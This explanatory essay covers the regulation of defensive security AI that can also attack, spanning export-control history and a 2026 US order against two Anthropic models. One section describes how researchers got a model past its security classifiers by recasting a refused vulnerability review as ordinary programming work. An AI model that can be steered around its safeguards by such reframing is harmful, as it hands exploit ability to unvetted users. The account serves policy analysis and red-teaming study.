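# Regulating defensive security AI that needs offensive capability

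## Why defenders need tools that can attack

Defensive security AI helps the makers and owners of computer systems find and fix weaknesses before an intruder exploits them. Some systems read source code for mistakes, while others attack a company's network at its request or take malicious software apart. Nearly all of this work requires an attacker's skills, so a system that does it well would also be useful to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. Security people call such tools dual-use. Governments and AI companies have to decide whether to control the tools themselves, their transfer, who may use them, or only the harm that some users do.

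A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. An exploit is code, or sometimes an input such as a specially built file, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker doesn't know about and that has no fix.

### Three jobs that need an attacker's skills

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A bank might hire a team to try to get from a receptionist's laptop to the payments system. If the team fails because it lacks skill, the bank learns little about whether a better intruder would succeed. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, describes researchers who break into a server to see what an attacker could do with a flaw, and notes that malicious attackers use the same methods.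 The difference is authorisation, and a request typed into an AI model seldom proves that the system's owner has given it.

Exploit discovery means searching for vulnerabilities and finding out which ones an attacker could use. Any large program has a long backlog of known bugs, most of them harmless, and its programmers can't fix them all at once. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts exploitation, which most people think only attackers do, as a stage of defensive work alongside discovery and patching. Exploiting a bug gives defenders proof that an attacker could use it, which helps them decide what to fix first.

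The third job, malware analysis, means taking hostile software apart to learn what it does and how to stop it. The analyst rarely has the source code and must work backwards from the machine instructions, often through layers of disguise added by the malware's author. If the malware got in through a vulnerability, the analyst has to recognise the exploit, which is hard for someone who doesn't know how to write one. Attackers also work backwards from machine instructions to look for flaws in commercial products whose source code is secret.

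Defensive jobs aren't equally dangerous. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists malware analysis, code review and incident response as work that a general-purpose model can support, and reserves the company's specially trained models for vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

### From a crash report to a patch

Suppose five volunteers maintain a free library (code that other programs use) for opening scanned documents. Hospitals, insurers and a phone maker have built it into their products. A user then reports that a damaged file makes the library crash.

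For the volunteers, the crash report is one of several hundred leads in the queue. If the queue is public, an attacker can follow the same lead with little effort, since somebody else has already found the spot. Both sides can also look for crashes themselves by fuzzing, which means using a program to feed malformed input to a piece of software over and over until something breaks. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) shows how AI can reduce the work involved. The security firm pointed an OpenAI model at zlib, a widely used compression library, and named a class of dangerous bugs to look for. In one day the model built test rigs for a dozen entry points and produced several findings, work that the firm estimated would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. The firm concluded that lack of expertise no longer keeps most attackers from running custom fuzzing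 campaigns.

A volunteer for the document library traces the crash. Each file begins by stating the picture's width and height. The library multiplies the two to calculate how many bytes of memory to reserve, at one byte per pixel, and stores the result as a 32-bit number, whose maximum is 4,294,967,295. A file that declares 65,536 by 65,537 pixels needs 4,295,032,832 bytes. The number rolls over like an old car's odometer, and the library reserves only 65,536 bytes. When it copies in the picture, it runs past the end of the reserved space and overwrites whatever is next in memory.

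The volunteer now builds the smallest file that triggers the fault every time. This file is a proof of concept, which shows that a vulnerability is real but falls short of a usable attack. All five defenders can watch it trigger the fault, which settles whether the flaw exists. An attacker who gets the file learns where the flaw is and has a way to crash the program. A crash is a nuisance on a phone but more serious on a hospital server that has to stay up.

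A working exploit takes much more work, because someone must arrange the overflow so that the bytes it writes make the program run the attacker's instructions. Modern systems make this harder by shuffling the layout of memory and running risky code inside a sandbox, a walled-off area with few privileges. Getting past these defenses often takes a second vulnerability. This was true of a flaw that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to OpenAI, V8 skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could assume that the position was valid and leave out the check that would have caught the error. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. The model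 also found the second flaw that an attacker would need to get out of V8's inner sandbox.

An attacker wants the exploit in order to break into a computer, for example by emailing a scanned letter to a hospital. The volunteers use it as evidence that the flaw is severe, which moves it to the top of the queue, and to learn which of the surrounding protections held. Without this kind of test, people sometimes misjudge severity. When OpenAI's researchers ran a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, on the Firefox browser, they found that 30 known issues were more severe than earlier reports had said, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

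Still, defenders don't always need the exploit. Sensible volunteers would fix this overflow based on the proof of concept alone, because the repair is a couple of lines. The case for building an exploit is stronger when a repair takes a lot of work, when the backlog is long, or when the product's maker refuses to believe the report.

The patch checks the picture's size before reserving any memory and rejects files that are too big. Yu, Guo and colleagues, who built an AI repair tool called PatchAgent, define the general task as taking an input that triggers the vulnerability and changing the program so that the input does no harm and the existing tests still pass. The volunteers can therefore use the exploit again, this time to test the repaired version. They should also look for the same mistake elsewhere, such as in the routine that reads thumbnails, because an attacker could easily adapt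 the exploit to any copy of the error that the patch leaves in place.

Publishing the patch helps attackers too. Anyone can compare the old version with the new one, see which lines changed, and use them to locate the flaw. The hospitals will take days or months to update, and their systems will still have the flaw until they do.

Finally the volunteers add the bad file to the automatic tests that run on every new version. This regression test stops a later rewrite from bringing the flaw back, and the defenders keep that benefit for good. An attacker gains almost nothing from it on an updated system. (In a public project, though, the test file is a ready-made proof of concept against every old copy still in use.)

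A ban on writing exploits would take away defenders' best evidence of how severe a vulnerability is and a good way to check that a fix works. A determined attacker could still work from the crash report, the proof of concept and the published patch.

### How far current systems have come

AI systems now carry out most of this sequence themselves. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers. The model is a version of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra with extra training in security work. The announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes it as a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes.

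The main test was on the Linux kernel, which controls access to a machine's resources on a great many servers and which developers have inspected and hardened for years. According to the announcement's figures, as given in Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948, or 55%, of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it managed to reproduce. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, had managed 166 exploits with the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and tasks. A better harness can raise a score by itself, but both models used the same one, so most of the nearly sixfold rise probably came from the model, unless the later run also spent a lot more on computing.

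OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the system that found the 948 Linux kernel flaws. "Scout" and "analyst" agents look for flaws, and later stages validate each one, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch. The system did all of this autonomously in a single run that cost $1.2 million in model usage. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per exploited vulnerability.

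Shao reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. About a third were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. Those flaws still endangered machines that lacked the fix. The system also used at least ten previously unseen exploitation techniques, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). All 948 exploits start from ordinary access to the machine and end with root, the highest level of control, which limits the danger because an intruder would first need some other way in.

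A defender wants to find and patch all 948 flaws, and so pays the full $1.2 million, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works on the target. Nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed, so the attacker won't pay exactly the $1,280 price per flaw, but the cost should be much closer to that than to the total.

A second measure is ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary applications and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. In each task, an agent is given a known vulnerability and must turn it into an exploit that runs code of the agent's choosing in a closed test environment. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had released only in August. OpenAI runs its own implementation of the benchmark, so these scores are better for comparing its models with each other than with results from elsewhere.

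OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's cyber capability as Critical, the top tier of its internal risk scale and one tier above GPT-5.6-Cyber's rating of High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, the first model to receive it. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to attack them without human direction. However, Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security lab Irregular reports similar limits from tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited several zero-days, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the "elite" class. It would be unwise to base a law on these limits,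 given the jump in capability between July and November.

Riley reports that Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, although the specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, did better on long multistep tasks. Most of the ability to attack is therefore already in the general-purpose model. This ability is not limited to OpenAI's models. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview could identify and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. A rule that covers only products labelled "cyber" would miss most of the capability it is meant to regulate.

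### Four points where the law can act

The earliest point at which a government can regulate a tool is while it is being made. It could require developers to test a model's cyber capability before finishing it, or forbid some kinds of tool outright. Such a rule takes effect before any harm occurs, but also before anyone knows who will use the tool or for what. General-purpose models are even harder to regulate this way, because the same training makes them good at both programming and attacking computer systems.

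The next is transfer, when a tool or the knowledge behind it passes to another person or country. Export controls apply here. Selling a hacking kit abroad is a transfer, but so is much ordinary repair work. If the five volunteers live in four countries, a researcher who emails them a working exploit with the bug report has sent an attack tool across several borders.

Access is a separate matter from transfer because most people who use a powerful AI model never hold a copy. They send requests to the company's servers, and the company can check who they are, monitor what they do and cut them off. These controls don't work for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

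The last point at which the law can intervene is when someone uses the tool. Anti-hacking laws punish people who enter systems without authorisation, whatever tool they use. A court can examine what the person did and whether the owner had agreed, which nobody could know when the tool was made. But by then the damage has happened, and the culprit may be unknown or in a country that won't extradite them.

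The main positions on regulation differ over which of these points should carry the weight:

- Those who would license transfers want exporters to get a government's permission before intrusion tools, or the models that can produce them, go to foreign buyers.
- Others would punish only misuse, leaving people free to build, share and study offensive tools as long as they don't attack systems without authorisation.
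- Supporters of vetting would give the most capable models only to users whose identity and purpose somebody has checked.
- Advocates of review before release want a government body to test the strongest models while their developers can still hold them back.
- The case for wide availability is that attackers will get these abilities anyway, so defenders everywhere, including five volunteers with no budget, should have them as early as possible.

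A government can adopt several of these at once. Hardly anyone in the debate objects to punishing misuse, but people disagree about what, if anything, a government should do before misuse occurs.

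## The Wassenaar dispute over licensing intrusion tools

The export controls that now apply to some AI exploit tools began as a response to spyware. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had supplied them with surveillance and censorship technology. Documents from Egypt showed that a British firm had offered the government FinFisher, a program for secretly taking over a target's computer.

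Human rights groups wanted officials to review sales of intrusion tools before they went through. In *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, Anderson (2015) and five organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that governments were using spyware against the journalists and activists who might hold them to account. Leaked files had just shown that Hacking Team, an Italian spyware vendor, counted Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Russia among its clients. Campaigners had taken some surveillance vendors to court, but it was unclear whether lawsuits would ever bring redress. A licence requirement lets officials examine the product, the destination and the likely use before anything ships, and it makes selling without permission a clear offence. It also creates a record of approved sales in a secretive industry.

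The coalition admitted that export controls would do nothing about vendors in countries outside the system. It still thought the controls were worthwhile because the more sophisticated products tended to come from countries inside it.

### What the 2013 agreement covers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of the European Union, that keeps common lists of military and dual-use goods. Changes need consensus, and the lists have no legal force until each government writes them into its own law. At least 22 outside states, including Israel, also apply either the Wassenaar dual-use list or the EU's version of it. In December 2013, the members adopted proposals from France and Britain to add tools for breaking into computers.

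The new entries all depend on the term "intrusion software". Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, quote its definition as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". The software must also either take or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. In the earlier document library example, an exploit that gets around the shuffled memory layout and runs the attacker's code meets the definition, while the damaged file that only crashes the program probably does not.

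But intrusion software is not itself on the list. A government that buys spyware gets a whole system: a console where an officer builds the spyware for a particular phone, a way of delivering it, and a channel for sending it orders and collecting what it steals. The entries cover the equipment around the spyware and the knowledge behind it. In the current US version they are:

- systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software (entry 4A005)
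- software specially designed or modified for the same jobs (4D004)
- "technology", meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software (4E001.c)

The drafters had good reason to leave exploits off the list. Researchers constantly share samples of malware and exploits, and a list that included them would treat anyone who carried an infected phone out of the country as an exporter. But the know-how entry partly undoes this exemption, because a researcher who could email a working exploit abroad without a licence might still need one to explain privately how it worked.

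### The American proposal of 2015

The EU added the entries to its list in 2014. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, was responsible for implementing them. On 20 May 2015 it proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Applicants would have had to explain in a letter what their product could do, and to hand over relevant source code if BIS asked.

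BIS promised to look favourably on exports to most American subsidiaries, to commercial partners in a group of friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would judge other exports case by case, with human rights as one consideration. It also said it would presumptively deny licences for products with zero-day or rootkit capabilities (a rootkit is malware that hides deep inside a system). BIS acknowledged that the entries covered penetration-testing products, which companies use for red teaming, and that the know-how entry included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The proposal therefore covered much ordinary security work, and BIS would by default have refused export licences for some of the most useful testing tools.

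Sergey Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, described how this would affect his laboratory. Many of the graduate students on his projects were foreign nationals. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", so he could have needed a licence to discuss an unpublished exploit with a student. Published research was exempt, but that was little help while the work was going on. His group had studied the security of "smart grid" devices, for instance, under a non-disclosure agreement that was a condition of access.

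Bratus also thought that BIS misunderstood how researchers learn from each other. BIS had reassured researchers that they could still exchange exploit samples freely. He replied that a recipient who gets a sample without an explanation has to repeat the whole analysis, and that defences against a broad class of attacks come from understanding why the attack works. Such a detailed explanation also creates the ability to attack, which the policy of presumptive denial targeted.

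The 2015 wording covered software specially designed for "communication with" intrusion software. A malware sandbox fits that description because it runs captured malware in a sealed environment so that analysts can watch what it does. Cisco had released a rescue tool that exploited the TeslaCrypt ransomware itself to recover the victim's decryption key, and on Bratus's reading, the tool met every part of the definition of intrusion software.

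Bratus's most far-sighted objection concerned automatic exploit generation, then a young research field. He argued that defenders succeed by working at the scale of a whole organisation or the whole internet, so a control on automation would favour attackers. OpenAI's run against the Linux kernel is the kind of automation he had in mind, though on a scale nobody was attempting in 2015.

Some of his examples are less convincing. He expected trouble for Metasploit and Nmap, two free tools that testers use every day, although the regulations exempt software that anyone can download. The exemption didn't cover the private training courses he also mentioned, or paid closed-source tools.

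Anderson and the human rights groups shared much of this criticism but still wanted controls. They proposed basing the controls on the customer. BIS would exempt mass-market security software, broadly permit sales of testing tools to private buyers, and limit the know-how control to transfers to governments or for military or police purposes. Spyware like FinFisher is expensive, needs continuing vendor support, and is sold to a small number of state agencies, so controls on sales to states would cover it without affecting most researchers. They also noted that the American draft was stricter than the Wassenaar text, which allowed the mass-market exemption. The draft would have burdened US companies but not their foreign competitors, with no gain for human rights because many spyware vendors were foreign.

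Companies also worried, among other things, about whether they could still send testing tools to their offices abroad. BIS received almost 300 comments. According to its later summary in the Federal Register (2022), the main complaints were that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and that the know-how control could cripple security research.

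### The changes of 2017 and the rule of 2021

BIS never put the proposal into force. The US government went back to the other Wassenaar members rather than soften the American rule alone, and the members published an amended text in December 2017.

The members replaced the language on operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control". This largely addresses the complaint about sandboxes, since analysts use a sandbox to watch malware, not to direct it against anyone. But the members kept "generation", so software specially designed to produce exploits is still on the list. They didn't directly address Bratus's objection about automatic exploit generation.

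A new note exempted know-how from the controls when people exchange it for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying, reporting or analysing a vulnerability with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a particular break-in with the people responsible for resolving it or coordinating that work. The exemption depends on both the recipient and the purpose, so two researchers who swap exploit techniques out of general interest don't qualify, although they may still be exempt if they intend to publish. Another new note exempted basic software updates that the system's owner has authorised.

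BIS issued a new US rule on 21 October 2021. It took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS made final adjustments that May. BIS received only 12 comments, down from almost 300 the previous time. The comment period was somewhat shorter, but the drop suggests that the changes had dealt with most of the objections.

### License Exception ACE

The new rule still puts the tools and know-how on the American control list. It differs from the 2015 proposal mainly in a broad exemption called License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. An exporter can use ACE without seeking anyone's approval, unless one of its restrictions applies.

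Whether a company needs a licence to export an intrusion tool depends first on where the buyer is. US export law sorts countries into lettered groups. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain the embargoed countries, such as Iran and Cuba. Group D contains countries that raise other security concerns, and a country can be in several of its subgroups. China and Russia are in both D:1 and D:5, Israel is in D:2, D:3 and D:4, and Taiwan is in D:3. The table shows when the current regulation, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, lets a company export a listed intrusion tool without a licence.

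| Buyer | Most countries | Only in D:2, D:3 or D:4 | D:1 or D:5 | E:1 or E:2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government body, or anyone acting for one | No licence | Licence, with narrow exceptions | Licence, with narrow exceptions | Licence |
| Bank, insurer, civil hospital or subsidiary of a US company | No licence | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Any other private buyer | No licence | No licence | Licence, except for vulnerability disclosure or incident response | Licence |

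"Government" here includes state research institutes, as well as telephone companies, airports and railways in which a government holds at least 25 percent of the voting shares. Under the narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, an exporter may send listed tools to their national incident response teams, and may send their police the digital traces of certain break-ins for an investigation.

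Licensing rules are looser for deemed exports. A Chinese graduate student in Bratus's laboratory could now see unpublished exploit research without a licence unless the student was acting for a government. An Iranian student would need a licence unless another exemption applied.

The last restriction is about use, and it holds for every buyer in every country. ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator. This is probably the part that matters most for spyware. When the police secretly infect a suspect's phone, the phone's owner hasn't authorised it, so on the plain wording a company would need a licence to sell them the tool even in a friendly country. (Some spyware also falls under older American controls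 on secret listening devices, which require a licence for every destination.)

ACE's test is authorisation, as in most anti-hacking law, and it doesn't mention human rights. The EU addresses human rights more directly by requiring member states to refuse a licence for sales to foreign armed forces and internal security services where there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the product for internal repression.

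### Selling an AI exploit finder abroad

Suppose an American company makes a program that searches software for flaws and builds working exploits for them, and a foreign customer wants to run a copy on its own machines. BIS publishes a flowchart for checking whether such a program is on the export control list.

If the company has put the program online for anyone to download, the export regulations don't apply. Otherwise, whether these entries cover the program depends on what it produces. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) exclude vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them and extracting data, so an AI system that stops at a bug report needs no licence under these entries. A system that the company designed to turn the bug into an exploit that defeats the computer's protections and runs outside code comes under 4D004, because it generates intrusion software.

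Products that contain strong encryption, as many testing tools do, fall instead under the older encryption entries, which have their own licence exception. In 2022 BIS added the same ban on unauthorised use to that exception, because otherwise a vendor could have escaped the ban by adding encryption.

If ACE is the exception that applies, a German carmaker or a bank in China can receive the program without a licence, but a private Chinese carmaker generally can't. The Chinese carmaker might qualify if the export were part of disclosing or fixing a vulnerability, but BIS specifically rejects improving a buyer's security in general as a reason. An Israeli ministry would also need a licence.

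Export licensing may not apply if the program stays on a server in the United States. A penetration tester asked BIS about running test software from an American server for clients overseas, and BIS replied that this is not an export. The tester ran the software in that example, whereas an AI company might let foreign customers log in and direct the tool themselves, and the guidance predates such services. If the reasoning carries over, the company would need no licence for the tool itself, and these entries would not cover the way most people use powerful AI models. Other governments may disagree. Bromley and Brockmann report that states differ on who counts as the exporter when software runs in the cloud, and on whether using software without downloading it is an export at all.

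### Sending its findings to a foreign vendor

Suppose the program finds the overflow in the document library, and its American user wants to warn a Chinese company that builds the library into its scanners. The user has a description of the flaw, a working exploit, and notes on getting it past the scanners' protections.

The description needs no licence, because information about a vulnerability and its causes isn't on the list. The exploit doesn't need one either, because BIS treats exploits as intrusion software, which the entries don't cover. The notes do count as know-how for developing intrusion software, but sending them to the scanner company so that it can fix the flaw is vulnerability disclosure, which is exempt. All three can go in one email. The disclosure note applies even if the recipient is a government body, but sending the exploit finder itself to a Chinese government body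 would require a licence whatever the purpose.

It seems odd that these entries never cover the exploit, which is the most dangerous attachment. The civilian export list wouldn't cover it even if the user sold it to a foreign broker instead. American arms export law might, since it can apply to military offensive exploits.

According to Bromley and Brockmann, some other governments have indicated that the Wassenaar entries do cover transfers of vulnerabilities and exploits, and one official described disclosure as the only exception. A company that develops exploits for use in spyware told them the same. This reading restricts more of the exploit trade, but it leaves researchers relying on the disclosure exception for every sample they send abroad. The American reading protects researchers better but leaves a gap for exploit brokers.

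### A general model that can also write exploits

General-purpose models are the hardest case because the software entry covers only products "specially designed" or modified for intrusion work. A model like GPT-6 Astra is trained to handle almost any request, so it is hard to argue that it was specially designed to generate intrusion software. The argument is easier for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI modified for security work, though OpenAI could answer that the purpose was to find and fix flaws. The entries would then cover one model and not the other based on OpenAI's intent, even though Irregular found the two broadly comparable.

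The harness around the model may be the clearest candidate for control. A harness built to turn bugs into exploits has an obvious purpose, even when the model inside it doesn't. But a buyer can rebuild a harness much more easily than a model.

A model's answers could also be exports, even if the model never leaves the server. If a user in China asks for a detailed method of getting an unpublished exploit past a particular protection, the reply could be know-how for developing intrusion software. BIS wrote its guidance with human consultants and trainers in mind, and it lists relevant questions for them, such as who is receiving the training and what they'll do with it. A company handling millions of automated requests can't easily answer those questions. Publishing a model's parameters avoids this problem because the regulations don't cover published software.

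The Wassenaar entries fit specialised exploit tools that a company ships to a customer, but they fit general-purpose AI models poorly. The US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 through a separate export order.

### Effects on research and sales

Evidence on the effects of these controls is thin, and much of it consists of forecasts. BIS predicted that its rule would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year, taking exporters 84 hours and costing them $2,520 in total. It based 120 of these on export records for existing categories. It had no records for the new intrusion entries, so it calculated a number of shipments from total US exports of telecom, computer and information services and assumed that 0.03% of them would need a licence, which gives the other 50. The estimate of 50 depends on that percentage, for which BIS published no data.

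The cost estimate also leaves out the work of deciding whether a licence is necessary. One commenter called it a gross underestimate, but BIS noted in the Federal Register that nobody offered a better figure. Another company warned that its staff would have to check a foreign bug hunter for government ties before discussing a flaw. BIS agreed that this would sometimes happen but kept the requirement. These burdens are plausible, but they don't show how many researchers dropped a project or stayed quiet about a flaw.

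Bromley and Brockmann argue that licensing spyware sales can prevent dangerous transfers and give governments a better view of the market, but they don't measure how often it has. Their evidence on enforcement is mixed. The EU has a catch-all power over unlisted surveillance products that the buyer may use for repression, but there are no reports of any member state using it. A British official told them that Britain's catch-all controls, which it widened in 2022, have stopped or at least captured exports of several types of surveillance technology. Companies have also reportedly exported phone-searching tools that fell just outside the technical definitions and so needed no licence.

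None of this shows whether the controls work, because there is little public record of vendors that were denied licenses or moved to another country.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France have since tried to deal with the wider market through the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort begun in London in February 2024. It covers spyware, hackers for hire, and the trade in vulnerabilities and exploits. The founding declaration, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2024), accepts that governments and companies have legitimate reasons to develop and use such tools, so the aim is to restrain the market rather than ban it.

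*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025), which is non-binding, followed in April 2025. Twenty-seven states, including the United States but not Israel, have endorsed it and committed to using export controls against irresponsible sales.

Most recently, on 11 November 2026, fourteen governments adopted guidelines for the companies themselves. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that under the guidelines vendors and their investors should vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure to comply will have to come from governments, which both buy these tools and license their export. The United States backed the guidelines, but human rights groups think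 they fall short, according to Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*.

Early signs from the code for states aren't encouraging. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*, from the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, cites a study that found little evidence of changed behaviour in any signatory. In seven of them, including the United States, France, Germany and Italy, spyware companies were still present or had infrastructure in place. Their presence doesn't prove that they made irresponsible sales, and the code was still new. A more basic difficulty is that, as The Record noted, the companies taking part, such as NCC Group and Thales, don't sell the kind of intrusion services that caused the concern.

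## The June 2026 export order on two AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used parts of export law outside the Wassenaar entries to bar all foreign nationals from two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. Its legal basis is doubtful, and the lawsuit challenging it ended without a ruling.

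### One model in two forms

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which the company rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. Fable 5 was available to the public, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) blocked most of its security work. A customer who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards might therefore gain abilities that Anthropic meant only for vetted defenders.

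According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours before the release trying to get past the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

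The government knew the release was coming, but it isn't clear whether officials had approved it. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that they had, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that officials had heard about the release several times and hadn't objected.

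### What the Amazon researchers did

Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that the safeguards should have blocked. Amazon hasn't publicly discussed the details. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

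By her account, the researchers took open-source code with published vulnerabilities and added new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems, and the model refused. When they presented the job as ordinary programming work, the model did it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

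Moussouris doesn't think this is a bypass. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works, as the volunteers with the document library did when they ran their exploit against the repaired version. She argued that no change to the model could stop this without making the model worse at repairing code.

The exercise showed that Fable 5 would do something its makers had tried to prevent. It couldn't show whether the jailbreak would let someone find a zero-day in a well-defended product, because all the flaws in the test code were already public or had been planted by the researchers.

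### The events of 12 June

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. An official said the government then spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. A source familiar with Anthropic gave the same deadline in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), and said nobody had mentioned such a threat before.

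A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

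Under export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder). The order therefore covered a British hospital, a German student in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic says it was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries.

The order was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters take effect at once and don't require public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce often sends them to chip companies about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

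Peter Swire, a former White House adviser who now teaches at Georgia Tech, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, that the administration used export controls but really wanted to block everyone, Americans included. If Anthropic's source described the phone call accurately, it supports him, because officials asked for the models to come down altogether. The president's executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary review of new models, with no power to stop a release, whereas export law was already available and carried penalties.

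### The government's case

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Reporters who saw the letter found no evidence of that risk in it and no explanation of why these two models needed restrictions.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made the argument more fully in a post the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could bypass the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and in Sacks's words, "Dario refused". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had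 patched the jailbreak.

Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. The company had warned that Mythos was dangerous enough to need regulation, and New Kerala (2026) quotes him as saying it was "difficult to fathom" how a jailbreak of a cyber weapon could be anything but serious. This is a fair point about the model, but it doesn't show how much of its ability this jailbreak had unlocked.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the order before a House committee on 14 July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said such work belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Other departments hadn't reviewed the order, and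 Kessler said no such review was necessary.

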